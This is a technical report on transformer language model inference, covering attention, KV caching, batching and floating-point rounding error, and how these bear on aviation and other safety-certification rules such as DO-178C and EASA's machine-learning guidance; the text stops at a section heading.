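# Provable bounds and predictability of transformer language models for safety certification

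## How a transformer language model runs, and what certifying it would mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every candidate for what comes next. Chatbots and coding agents run on these models, which build answers by repeating this prediction. In safety certification, an authority such as an aviation regulator accepts evidence that a component is fit for a stated use. For aircraft software, the evidence normally has to show that the component behaves as specified and stays within fixed limits on memory and running time. Engineers built language models for other goals, mainly general usefulness and speed. How far the models could meet a certifier's requirements depends on details of how they run, which are easiest to see by following one request through the system.

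### From text to scores

The input to a transformer language model is a sequence of tokens. Each token is a short piece of text (a word or part of one) with an integer identifier. A small program called the tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens by fixed rules. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. The English–German version had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens.

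The network replaces each identifier with an embedding, a vector of numbers that training has fixed for that token, and adds information about the token's position. In the original model, the vector had 512 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights. Each layer has two parts, self-attention and a feed-forward network.

Self-attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the output is

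$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query and key vector, and the superscript $T$ marks the transpose, so the entry of $QK^{T}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of query $i$ with key $j$. This dot product determines how strongly position $i$ draws on position $j$. Softmax exponentiates each entry and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, giving positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by $V$ then gives each position a weighted average of the value vectors. A language model also masks later tokens by setting the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get no weight.

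Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Vaswani and colleagues used $d = 64$, so the raw scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by 8 reduces it to 1. They suspected that without the division, softmax would operate where its gradient is nearly zero, which slows training. Each layer of their model ran eight such computations ("heads") in parallel and combined the results with one more matrix.

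The feed-forward network takes each position by itself and computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

This is two matrix products with a simple nonlinear step between them, where the $W$s and $b$s are learned weights. The layer adds each part's output to that part's input and normalises the sum. Attention is the only step at which positions interact (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*).

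After the last layer, one more matrix product turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The trip from token identifiers to logits is a forward pass, and inference means running forward passes with the weights unchanged. For a certifier the forward pass has an attractive feature. In an ordinary dense model it contains no loop or branch that depends on the meaning of the text, so two prompts of the same length call for the same operations. (Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, since they send different tokens through different blocks of weights.)

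### Choosing a token and repeating

Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always picks the token with the highest logit. With sampling, the engine applies softmax to the logits and draws a token at random with the resulting probabilities. It first divides the logits by the temperature, so values below 1 favour the tokens with the highest logits. Top-p restricts the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. The running example in Gordic's *Inside vLLM* uses a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random generator, so fixing the sampler's starting state also fixes the draw.

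Greedy decoding does not guarantee repeatable output on ordinary servers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. The rule for picking a token was the same in every run, but the logits it was applied to varied.

The chosen token goes onto the end of the sequence, and the computation runs again. vLLM is a widely used inference engine, the software that schedules requests and runs the model's operations on the GPU. According to Gordic, it stops when the request reaches a length limit, when the model emits its end-of-text token or a stop token set by the user, or when a stop phrase appears in the output. Any bound on running time has to rest on the length limit, because the other conditions depend on what the model generates and may never be met.

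### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Each new token requires the keys and values of every earlier token. The mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones, so adding a token doesn't change the earlier keys and values. Engines therefore store them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

Inference therefore has two phases. Prefill processes all the prompt tokens in parallel, fills the cache and produces the first output token. Decode produces the rest one at a time. Each decode step takes in only the latest token, computes its query, key and value, and attends over everything in the cache. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) describes prefill as compute-bound and decode as memory-bound, because each decode step has to fetch all the weights to process a single token per request. In its measurements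 of Mistral-7B on one A100 GPU, the matrix products for one decode token took nearly as long as those for 128 prefill tokens.

A token's cached entry depends on all the tokens before it, as Kwon and colleagues note, because from the second layer on the vector at each position already includes information from earlier tokens. For example, the token "bank" has different keys and values after "river" than after "savings". An engine can therefore reuse a cached entry for another request only if both requests contain exactly the same tokens up to and including that entry's token.

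Engines exploit this structure to serve many users quickly. Continuous batching, which Agrawal and colleagues credit to the Orca system, lets requests join or leave the running batch after every step, so no request has to wait for the slowest one to finish. Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces and processes them over several steps, so that the prompt doesn't stall decoding for other requests. Paging divides the cache into small blocks of equal size and keeps a table of their locations, much as an operating system manages memory. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with blocks of four tokens, a seven-token sequence is stored in physical blocks 3 and 7. Kwon and colleagues introduced paging with vLLM. They found that earlier systems, which reserved one unbroken stretch of memory per request, filled only 20.4% to 38.2% of their cache memory with actual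 tokens. Prefix reuse keeps the blocks of finished requests, so a new prompt with the same opening can skip that part of prefill. The engine described in *SGLang* (2023) finds the shared opening in a tree of stored token sequences, while vLLM looks up hashes of 16-token blocks.

The same server can thus process one prompt in many different ways. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) note that the request may be batched with different requests, split into chunks of different sizes, or have its prefix read from the cache on one run and recomputed on the next. These differences would not change the logits in exact arithmetic, but they can on a real chip, where rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition.

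### What an authority accepts

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* defines safety assurance as all the activities and artefacts that give sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable. Certification is the regulator's acceptance of that justification, and it applies to one fixed artefact in one stated use.

For a language model, the artefact includes much more than the file of weights. Qin and colleagues define "the same configuration" to include the weights, the number formats and every aspect of the platform and implementation that can affect a value. By that definition, a new compiler version or a different GPU makes a different artefact, even if the weights are unchanged. The weights also have to stay fixed. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is static after training, from learning AI, which keeps adapting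 in operation. According to a passage of its roadmap quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, assurance of learned AI can form part of system design and validation. A model with frozen weights counts as learned AI. If a provider may replace a hosted model from one week to the next, an authority has nothing fixed to examine.

The stated use matters as much, because aviation rules require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. "Answer any question" hardly counts as an intended function in this sense. Suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot might, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes it among the use cases in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the *Concept Paper*.

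Conventional software comes with a chain of evidence. For example, one requirement might be that a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A designer turns the requirement into a design, a programmer turns the design into a few lines of code, and a tester writes a test that exercises those lines. A reviewer can then trace each requirement to its code and each line of code back to its requirement. No such chain links a requirement to an individual weight in a transformer. The number in row 12, column 300 of some $W_1$ has its value because a training procedure adjusted it, along with billions of others, to reduce prediction error over a body of text. The FAA's roadmap observes that conventional assurance techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* adds that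 existing practices do not consider assurance requirements for data-driven learning.

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", meaning planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance and generalises robustly. Requirements still govern the system as a whole, but below that level the evidence concerns the data (whether they are correct, complete and representative) and the trained model's performance on inputs it has not seen before. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in aviation. A language model in service would need both requirements tracing and learning assurance, because its tokeniser, scheduler, cache manager and kernels are conventional code that could in principle be traced to requirements,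 while its weights could not.

### Four separate claims

People who call a language model "predictable" may mean any of four things. The first is that its output is repeatable, meaning that under a fixed configuration, the same prompt and sampler state always give bitwise-identical logits. Qin and colleagues call this "deterministic". The second is that its resource use is bounded, meaning that no permitted request can exceed a fixed number of bytes or milliseconds. The third is that the learned function is correct with respect to a stated property, meaning that the property holds for every input it covers. For example, the property might be that changing the spelling of a call sign never changes the runway named in the answer. The fourth is that the whole system is safe, meaning that in its stated use, together with its operators, monitors and fallbacks, it introduces no unacceptable hazard.

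An engine can be perfectly repeatable and still give unsafe outputs. Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of an engine that always returns all-zero logits and token number zero. Suppose that its vocabulary consists of "climb", "descend" and "hold", numbered 0, 1 and 2. It would output "climb" for every prompt, even with another aircraft directly overhead. Yet it would pass every test of bitwise repeatability under any load, and its memory and time would be trivial to bound.

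Repeatability does not guarantee bounded time either. The definition that Qin and colleagues use compares two runs only at the outputs both have reached, so an engine that accepts a request but never answers does not violate it. The third claim can also hold where the first fails. If an engine blocks every token sequence except "positive" and "negative", the answer must be one of those two words, but it may still change from run to run.

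A component can satisfy its stated property and still be unsafe, because the property was the wrong one or because the crew misread the output. A system may also be acceptably safe even if nobody can fully verify one of its components. EASA allows for this with separate guidance on risk mitigation, reasoning that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box".

Repeatability means that a certifier's test results remain valid after testing. If a tester records the answer to a prompt, a repeatable engine will return the same answer in service under any load, and an accident investigator can replay the request later. Repeatability offers no assurance about prompts that nobody tried.

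Each part of a running model raises its own question for a certifier:

- Arithmetic: how far can rounding move a logit from its exact value?
- Kernels and inference engine: does a prompt give the same logits whatever else the server is processing?
- Memory: how much can the largest permitted request occupy?
- Timing: how long can the last token take to arrive, in the worst case and on given hardware?
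- Software stack: how much code lies between the weights and the chip, and who has checked it?
- Learned function: which properties hold for every input in a stated set, and which have only survived testing?
- Training: can a second party rerun it and get the same weights, and what can anyone prove about the result?
- Surroundings: which limits can conventional code enforce, whatever the model produces?

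## What aviation and other safety rules ask of learned components

Under civil aircraft safety rules, engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and grade each failure by the harm it could do. The grade determines the software's assurance level, from A to E, and how much evidence the authority expects. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), ARP4754, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, sets the system-level requirements, and the levels in the software standard DO-178 follow from them. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011.

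| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | 71 | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a large loss of safety margin | $10^{-7}$ | 69 | Statements and decisions |
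| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | $10^{-5}$ | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor: slightly heavier workload or smaller margin | $10^{-3}$, for reference only | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | None |

The limits come from FAA and EASA guidance for large aeroplanes, and those for small aircraft are less strict. A rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Developers still have to justify a Level E classification to the authority, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

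These limits apply to failures of the aircraft's systems. DO-178C states that meeting a software level does not give the software a failure rate. Confidence in the software comes instead from the rigour of its development. *Bounding the Black Box* presents aviation as proof that quantitative safety thresholds are possible for highly complex systems, which is right for hardware and for the system as a whole, but not for software.

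A learned component fits this arrangement badly because it has a measurable error rate. Suppose a model suggests radio frequencies ten times per flight hour and gets one suggestion in 10,000 wrong. If nobody catches the errors, the failure rate is $10^{-3}$ per hour, which would be tolerable for a minor failure but 100 times too high for a major one.

### What DO-178C requires

At levels A to C, developers have to trace system requirements to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements, and then to source code. At level D, they can stop tracing at the high-level requirements. They must still show that the finished program meets those requirements on the target computer, but most of the objectives concerning the code's internals no longer apply. Because nobody can trace a neural network's weights to requirements, level D is the natural place to start certifying one.

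*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the FAA's first worked case, a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a level D function. It described the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training procedure and test results to the FAA, and the company and the agency agreed on a method of compliance. The network still had to meet the normal requirements for level D.

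Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Under the rule from the previous section, a warning must sound below 500 feet with the landing gear up. One test that triggers the warning covers the statement. Covering the decision also requires a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A further requires evidence that each condition independently affects the outcome, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the altitude changed and one with only the gear changed.

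Coverage is almost useless to a certifier assessing a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Coverage is still useful for the tokeniser, scheduler and cache manager, because they contain branches.

Requirements on time and memory are more direct. At levels A to C, reviewers must check the source code for stack and memory use, floating-point arithmetic, contention for shared resources, cache management and worst-case execution time (WCET), which engineers estimate by analysis, measurement or both. Reviewers also check the software's architecture for unbounded recursion. For a language model, a hard limit on output length resolves the concern about recursion.

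Configuration control requires a unique identity for every item, a baseline, a record of every change, and an archive. Before approval, the developer must also show that the executable program can be regenerated from the archived source. For an inference engine, that means rebuilding the binary from its code with the recorded compiler. It is less clear what the requirement means for the weights. Archiving the file is enough if they count as data, but if they count as the output of a build, the developer must repeat the training run to regenerate them.

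### The draft standard for machine learning

Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for the aerospace industry, has been preparing a standard for systems whose behaviour is learned from data. It will be numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. The committee presented its seventh draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. According to the slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), issue 1 covers only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, up to assurance level C, so an applicant whose hazard assessment gives level A or B cannot use it.

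Issue 1 has missed its planned date of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The page also lists a separate gap analysis on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, so ED-324 still appears to exclude reinforcement learning. The level C ceiling remains provisional until the text comes out.

Most language models would not fit this scope, because developers usually tune chat models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the committee has left reinforcement learning for issue 2. Pretraining itself is arguably supervised, with the next token of the text serving as the label.

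The draft's idea of correctness also differs from DO-178C's. The slides describe safety in machine learning as synonymous with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A deployed model is then either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so a model that errs less often than its threshold allows can count as correct. The draft treats graphics processors as random hardware, along with sensors and data links. That makes sense for a chip that breaks down, but it doesn't obviously cover logits that shift because the server batched a request differently, when the chip is working as designed.

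According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the deployed artefact. The agency has asked applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and to show that the deployed system meets them:

- precision, meaning agreement with the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions
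- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes of input
- completeness of the data over the valid inputs

### EASA's proposals

Europe is also developing binding rules. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published it on 10 November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the generic framework into the rules for each aviation domain, as Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports. At the end of May 2026, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* page did not yet list this second proposal. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists generative models among the technologies to which EASA expects to extend the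 framework later.

The agency's Concept Paper, which is guidance and not law, is further along. Issue 2, from March 2024, applied only to machine learning. In it, EASA classed large language models as "hybrid AI", which it left for a later issue. That is an odd category for a plain neural network, but Waller kept it in a set of agency slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Proposed Issue 3 followed on 3 June 2026. EASA's announcement (2026) says the issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and invites comments until 12 August.

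mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters of the proposed issue. By its account, the issue explicitly covers language models, allows off-the-shelf models under strict limits on how critical their function may be, and leaves out artificial general intelligence as something nobody can presently certify. The post describes the aim as bounding and managing uncertainty, because nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system. A blogger's summary is weak evidence for these details, and the issue is still a proposal. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency was treating language models as a research topic at its annual AI conference in September.

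For machine learning in general, EASA's objectives are more settled. Bezzecchi and colleagues list independent test data, quantifiable bounds on generalisation (objective LM-04) and robustness to small input changes. At first, EASA will accept only components below levels A and B, trained offline by supervised learning. Applicants must also define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model must work, and show that no safety gaps remain within it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into hypercubes and checking the density of data in each.

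Operating limits can be set as ranges of altitude, airspeed and visibility, but text has no comparable variables. Even if every prompt were 20 tokens long, a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens would allow about $10^{91}$ prompts. Nearly all of them would be gibberish, and there is no agreed way to define the boundary of the rest. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) makes the general point that no finite test set can certify correctness over a complete and potentially large input space. An applicant with a language model would do better to narrow the input first, for example to a fixed list of request types with numerical fields.

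EASA separates the trained model from its implementation. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and Daedalean, sets out a W-shaped process in which the developer trains the model and verifies the learning, then implements the model for the target platform and verifies the resulting inference model separately. Separate verification matters because a network trained in one number format on a cluster may run in a coarser format on an aircraft computer. Applicants must document any such transformation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour (LM-06). A later change of platform calls for an impact analysis because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

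The draft ED-324 similarly requires developers to show that the model keeps its performance when they map it onto the real architecture. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers can assess this only after integration. From there, the existing software and hardware standards apply unchanged. Limits on memory and running time therefore apply to the learned component through DO-178C, whatever the new documents add.

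### Cars, industrial systems and medical devices

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. Its levels also run from A to D, but D is the strictest. The software part requires an upper estimate of execution time, storage and communication resources. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this framework to AI in production vehicles. It calls for data management, an argued safety case and safety requirements on the AI system. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

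IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. At the strictest level, a continuously operating function may have between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour. The 2010 edition recommends fixed resource allocation and guaranteed maximum cycle times, more strongly as the level rises. It mentions AI only for fault correction and advises against that use from the second level up. The committee was still revising that edition in 2025.

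ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes, depending on whether existing safety standards are enough, additional methods can close the gap, or no known methods can. The report is informative and sets no requirements. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was under development in 2025 to supply them.

Medical device makers follow IEC 62304, last amended in 2015, which grades software by the injury it could contribute to. For the two higher grades, a manufacturer that uses third-party software that lacks adequate development records has to specify what the software must do and the platform it needs. A downloaded model and an open-source inference engine would probably count as such software.

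Medical rules on updates are less strict than aviation's. The US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance in December 2024 that lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to an AI-enabled device and later make them without a new submission.

### Do the rules demand determinism?

Much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are deterministic comes from using the word for both repeatable outputs and behaviour that engineers can predict on new inputs. Engineers often say that certification requires deterministic software and so excludes neural networks. EUROCAE comes close to this view when it calls AI systems "fundamentally non-deterministic" in the description of its AI group. Bezzecchi and colleagues trace existing standards to the assumption that engineers can verify behaviour "through deterministic testing", but they also insist that a trained model's outputs are neither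 random nor unpredictable.

Safety rules mostly do not require determinism in the sense of repeatable outputs. The plainest requirement for it appeared in DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, and applied to tools. A tool could qualify only if it gave the same output for the same input in the same environment. For the airborne program, DO-178C requires bounded time and memory and a build that can be regenerated, but none of its objectives requires bitwise-identical outputs.

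The wording on repeatability is even looser in other documents. IEC 61508 lists it among the desirable properties of testing. The AI Act, to which EASA's proposal responds, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness, which a model could do while varying its wording. The FAA's six characteristics do not include repeatability, nor do the committee's slides on ED-324 or the summary of expected evidence that EASA (2026) gave to Asia-Pacific aviation directors in September. The EASA summary also does not mention memory or running time.

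An applicant without repeatable outputs would find the required evidence much harder to produce, and at the higher levels perhaps impossible. A DO-178C test case needs an expected result and a pass criterion. A tolerance can allow for small variation in a number, but it is much harder to write one for a sentence. The FAA's sensitivity measure has the same problem. It compares outputs before and after a small change of input, so if the output varies even when the input stays the same, the measurement mixes the model's sensitivity with noise from the server.

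The table sets the main items of evidence against the parts of a language model they concern.

| Evidence | Where the demand comes from | What it would mean for a language model | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined function and operating domain | EASA, FAA | A closed list of request types, languages and prompt lengths | Safe |
| Requirements traced to code | DO-178C, levels A to C | Possible for the engine and kernels, not for the weights | Correct |
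| Structural coverage | DO-178C, levels A to C | Useful for the engine, uninformative for the forward pass | Correct |
| Sound arithmetic | DO-178C, levels A to C | A limit on how far rounding can move a logit | Correct |
| Worst-case running time | DO-178C, levels A to C; ISO 26262; IEC 61508 | A deadline for the last token of the longest permitted answer | Bounded |
| Worst-case memory | DO-178C, levels A to C; ISO 26262 | Room for the weights, working memory and largest KV cache | Bounded |
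| Fixed configuration and regenerable build | DO-178C, levels A to D | Frozen weights, engine, compiler and chip | Repeatable |
| Repeatable outputs | No outright demand; testing relies on them | The same logits under any server load | Repeatable |
| Implementation faithful to the trained model | EASA, draft ED-324 | No loss of performance after a change of number format or chip | Correct |
| Bound on generalisation | EASA | An error rate on unseen prompts, with stated confidence | Correct |
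| Stability and robustness | EASA, FAA | Limited change in the answer when the wording changes slightly | Correct |
| Monitoring and risk mitigation | EASA | Conventional code and people that catch bad outputs | Safe |

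## Rounding error and number formats

At levels A to C, DO-178C requires reviewers to check a program's floating-point arithmetic. For a language model, they would need to know how much rounding can change a logit, and whether that is enough to change the chosen token.

### Floating-point numbers

Floating-point is a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a fixed count of significant binary digits, and an exponent that sets its size. Because the digit count is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers get larger. In BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125 and the next after 256 is 258. When a result falls between two neighbouring numbers, the chip rounds it to the nearer one.

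The unit roundoff $u$ is the largest relative error that this rounding can make. With $p$ significant bits, $u = 2^{-p}$.

| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff $u$ | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | $2^{-24} \approx 6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| FP16 | 11 | $2^{-11} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | $2^{-8} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |

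FP16 and BF16 take up the same space. BF16 gives up three bits of precision for a much wider range, so it rarely overflows.

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The two small numbers together make about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap above 1, so adding 1 last gives 1.0078125. If the chip starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds back to 1. Adding 0.0027 also rounds back to 1, so the total is 1. In mathematical terms, floating-point addition is not associative. FP32 gives the same total in either order here, but 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ in their last bits even in FP32. (The next section explains what makes the order vary on a server.)

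### The error of one dot product

A forward pass consists mostly of dot products, and each logit is itself the dot product of the final vector with one row of the output matrix. Suppose a kernel computes $s = \sum x_i y_i$ over $n$ terms. In the standard model of rounding, every operation returns the exact result multiplied by some $1 + \delta$ with $|\delta| \le u$. Each term picks up one such factor from its multiplication and one from every addition it passes through, of which there are at most $n - 1$. The computed sum is therefore

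$$\hat{s} = \sum_i x_i y_i (1 + \theta_i)$$

where each $1 + \theta_i$ is a product of at most $n$ factors. If $nu < 1$, this product is at most $(1+u)^n \le e^{nu} \le 1/(1-nu)$ and at least $(1-u)^n \ge 1 - nu$. Both limits keep $|\theta_i|$ within $g = nu/(1-nu)$, so

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le g \sum_i |x_i y_i|$$

The bound holds for every order of addition, because each term goes through at most $n-1$ additions. Sums computed in two different orders can therefore differ by at most twice the bound.

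A common vector length in models of about 8 billion parameters is $n = 4096$. In FP32, this gives $nu = 2^{12} \times 2^{-24} = 2^{-12}$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$, and $g$ is almost the same. If every product has size 1 and the signs are mixed so that the true sum is 64, the bound allows an error of about 1, or 1.6% of the answer, because the terms largely cancel while their errors might not. The errors usually cancel too, which makes the actual error far smaller, but a worst-case argument can't rely on this.

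If the kernel also kept its running total in BF16, $nu$ would be $2^{12} \times 2^{-8} = 16$. The derivation needs $nu < 1$, so it would give no bound. The computed sum can also be wrong in practice. A kernel that adds 4,096 ones in BF16, one after another, never gets past 256, because 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258 and the tie-breaking rule rounds it to 256. Adding the terms in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, would avoid this. Each term would pass through only 12 additions, and $g$ would be about 0.05.

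In practice, kernels accumulate in FP32. The product of two BF16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits, which fit into FP32's 24, so rounding occurs only in the additions. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) examined the machine instructions of the main inference kernels on an A100 GPU and found that most of the important ones do their internal arithmetic in FP32. The remaining error arises mostly when a kernel writes its result to memory in 16 bits. For a result near 64, rounding to BF16 can add an error of up to 0.25.

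In their measurements, this final rounding contributed more error than the arithmetic in almost every kernel. The exception was attention, where vLLM's kernels defaulted to TF32, a format with only 11 significant bits, even in a nominally FP32 run. A reviewer who relied on the setting's name would have assumed the wrong unit roundoff.

Rounding to 16 bits always turns the same number into the same result, so two machines can disagree only if their FP32 sums already differ slightly. The final rounding then either removes the difference or, if the sums fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, enlarges it to a full BF16 step. Zhu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that differences between machines are "strictly a kernel boundary problem".

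### Through the layers

*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the worst-case rounding error through each part of a transformer. Most recent models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The squares are never negative, so their sum involves no cancellation, and the relative error of each entry is at most about $3.5u + g/2$ for any input. LayerNorm, an older method, subtracts the mean first. When one entry is much larger than the rest, as often happens in large models, LayerNorm's error bound can grow with the square root of the vector length.

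Softmax over $n$ tokens adds a relative error of up to about $(n+3)u$. In FP32, that is 6% for a context of a million tokens. The bound is much tighter if attention concentrates on a few tokens, because the other exponentials are too small to change the running total. For a million tokens of which only 100 matter, Budzinskiy and colleagues get a bound of about $140u$, or less than 0.001%. The tighter bound requires the largest score to come early in the sum. They point out that trained models often put most of their attention on the first few tokens, but a certifier would have to check this for the specific model.

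Softmax can also amplify errors in its input. Suppose two tokens both have an attention score of 100, and BF16 rounding moves one up and the other down by a relative error of $2^{-8}$. The scores now differ by 0.78, which changes the weights from 50:50 to about 69:31.

Each block adds its output to its input, so an incoming error is carried forward unchanged and also passes through the block. For a feed-forward block, Budzinskiy and colleagues show that, to first order,

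$$\text{error out} \le \text{new error} + \left(1 + \tfrac{8}{7}\,W K\right) \times \text{error in}$$

where $W$ is the product of the norms of the two weight matrices and $K$ measures how sensitive the normalisation step is to changes in its input. (A small correction to the factor is left out here.) These factors multiply from block to block. A 32-layer model has 64 blocks, so a factor of 1.05 per block would amplify an early error 23 times, and a factor of 1.5 would amplify it about $10^{11}$ times. $K$ shrinks as the vector passing through the layers grows, so the bound depends on that growth as well as on the weights. Zhu and colleagues did measure exponential growth of the mean squared error with depth in Qwen3-14B.

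This analysis is the closest thing to a proved limit on rounding error for a whole transformer, but a certifier could not use it as it stands. It leaves out the KV cache, overflow and mixture-of-experts models, and gives no numerical values for the second-order terms. It stops at the final vector, one matrix product short of the logits, and it assumes that the chip rounds exponentials correctly. The floating-point standard, IEEE 754, doesn't require this, and maths libraries on different platforms give different results, as Karim (2026) points out in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*.

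### When rounding changes a token

A limit on logit error would guarantee that machines agree on many token choices. Suppose no computed logit is more than $e$ from its exact value. Rounding can then lower the top logit by at most $e$ and raise any other by at most $e$, so if the exact values of the top two differ by more than $2e$, every machine that meets the error limit chooses the same token. An engine has only its computed logits, whose gap may be $2e$ larger than the exact one, so it would need a computed gap of more than $4e$ to guarantee that all the other machines agree.

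A suitable $e$ is hard to find. Karim compared an integer version of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a floating-point reference at 512 positions, and the largest logit difference was 0.21. With that as $e$, the argument would cover any token that leads by more than 0.42. But 0.21 is the maximum measured on one test sequence, and other inputs could exceed it.

Near-ties are common enough that the margin argument fails over long outputs. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps below 0.001 at 0.7% to 1.4% of decoding steps. At a rate of 1%, a 256-token answer has a 92% chance of containing at least one near-tie if the steps are independent, and a 32,768-token output would contain about 330. BF16 also produces exact ties, because its numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Once one token changes, the two runs are processing different texts, and the margin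 argument no longer applies to later tokens.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them trained to write out long reasoning. They ran each model with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviations across those configurations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the two reasoning models, on two sets of mathematics problems.

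| Format | Accuracy on AIME'24 | Answer length on AIME'24 | Accuracy on MATH500 | Answer length on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.04 points | 2,774 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 1.12 points | 2,090 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 points | 139 tokens |

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three answers. The variation in length is more striking. It also matters for timing, because a test on one configuration is a poor guide to how long the same prompt will run on another. The models without reasoning training varied much less. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in BF16, the standard deviations on AIME'24 were 1.71 points in accuracy and 211 tokens in length.

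FP32 reduces the problem but does not remove it. On MATH500, over 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point with BF16, and 2.2% still did with FP32.

### What the floating-point remedies cost

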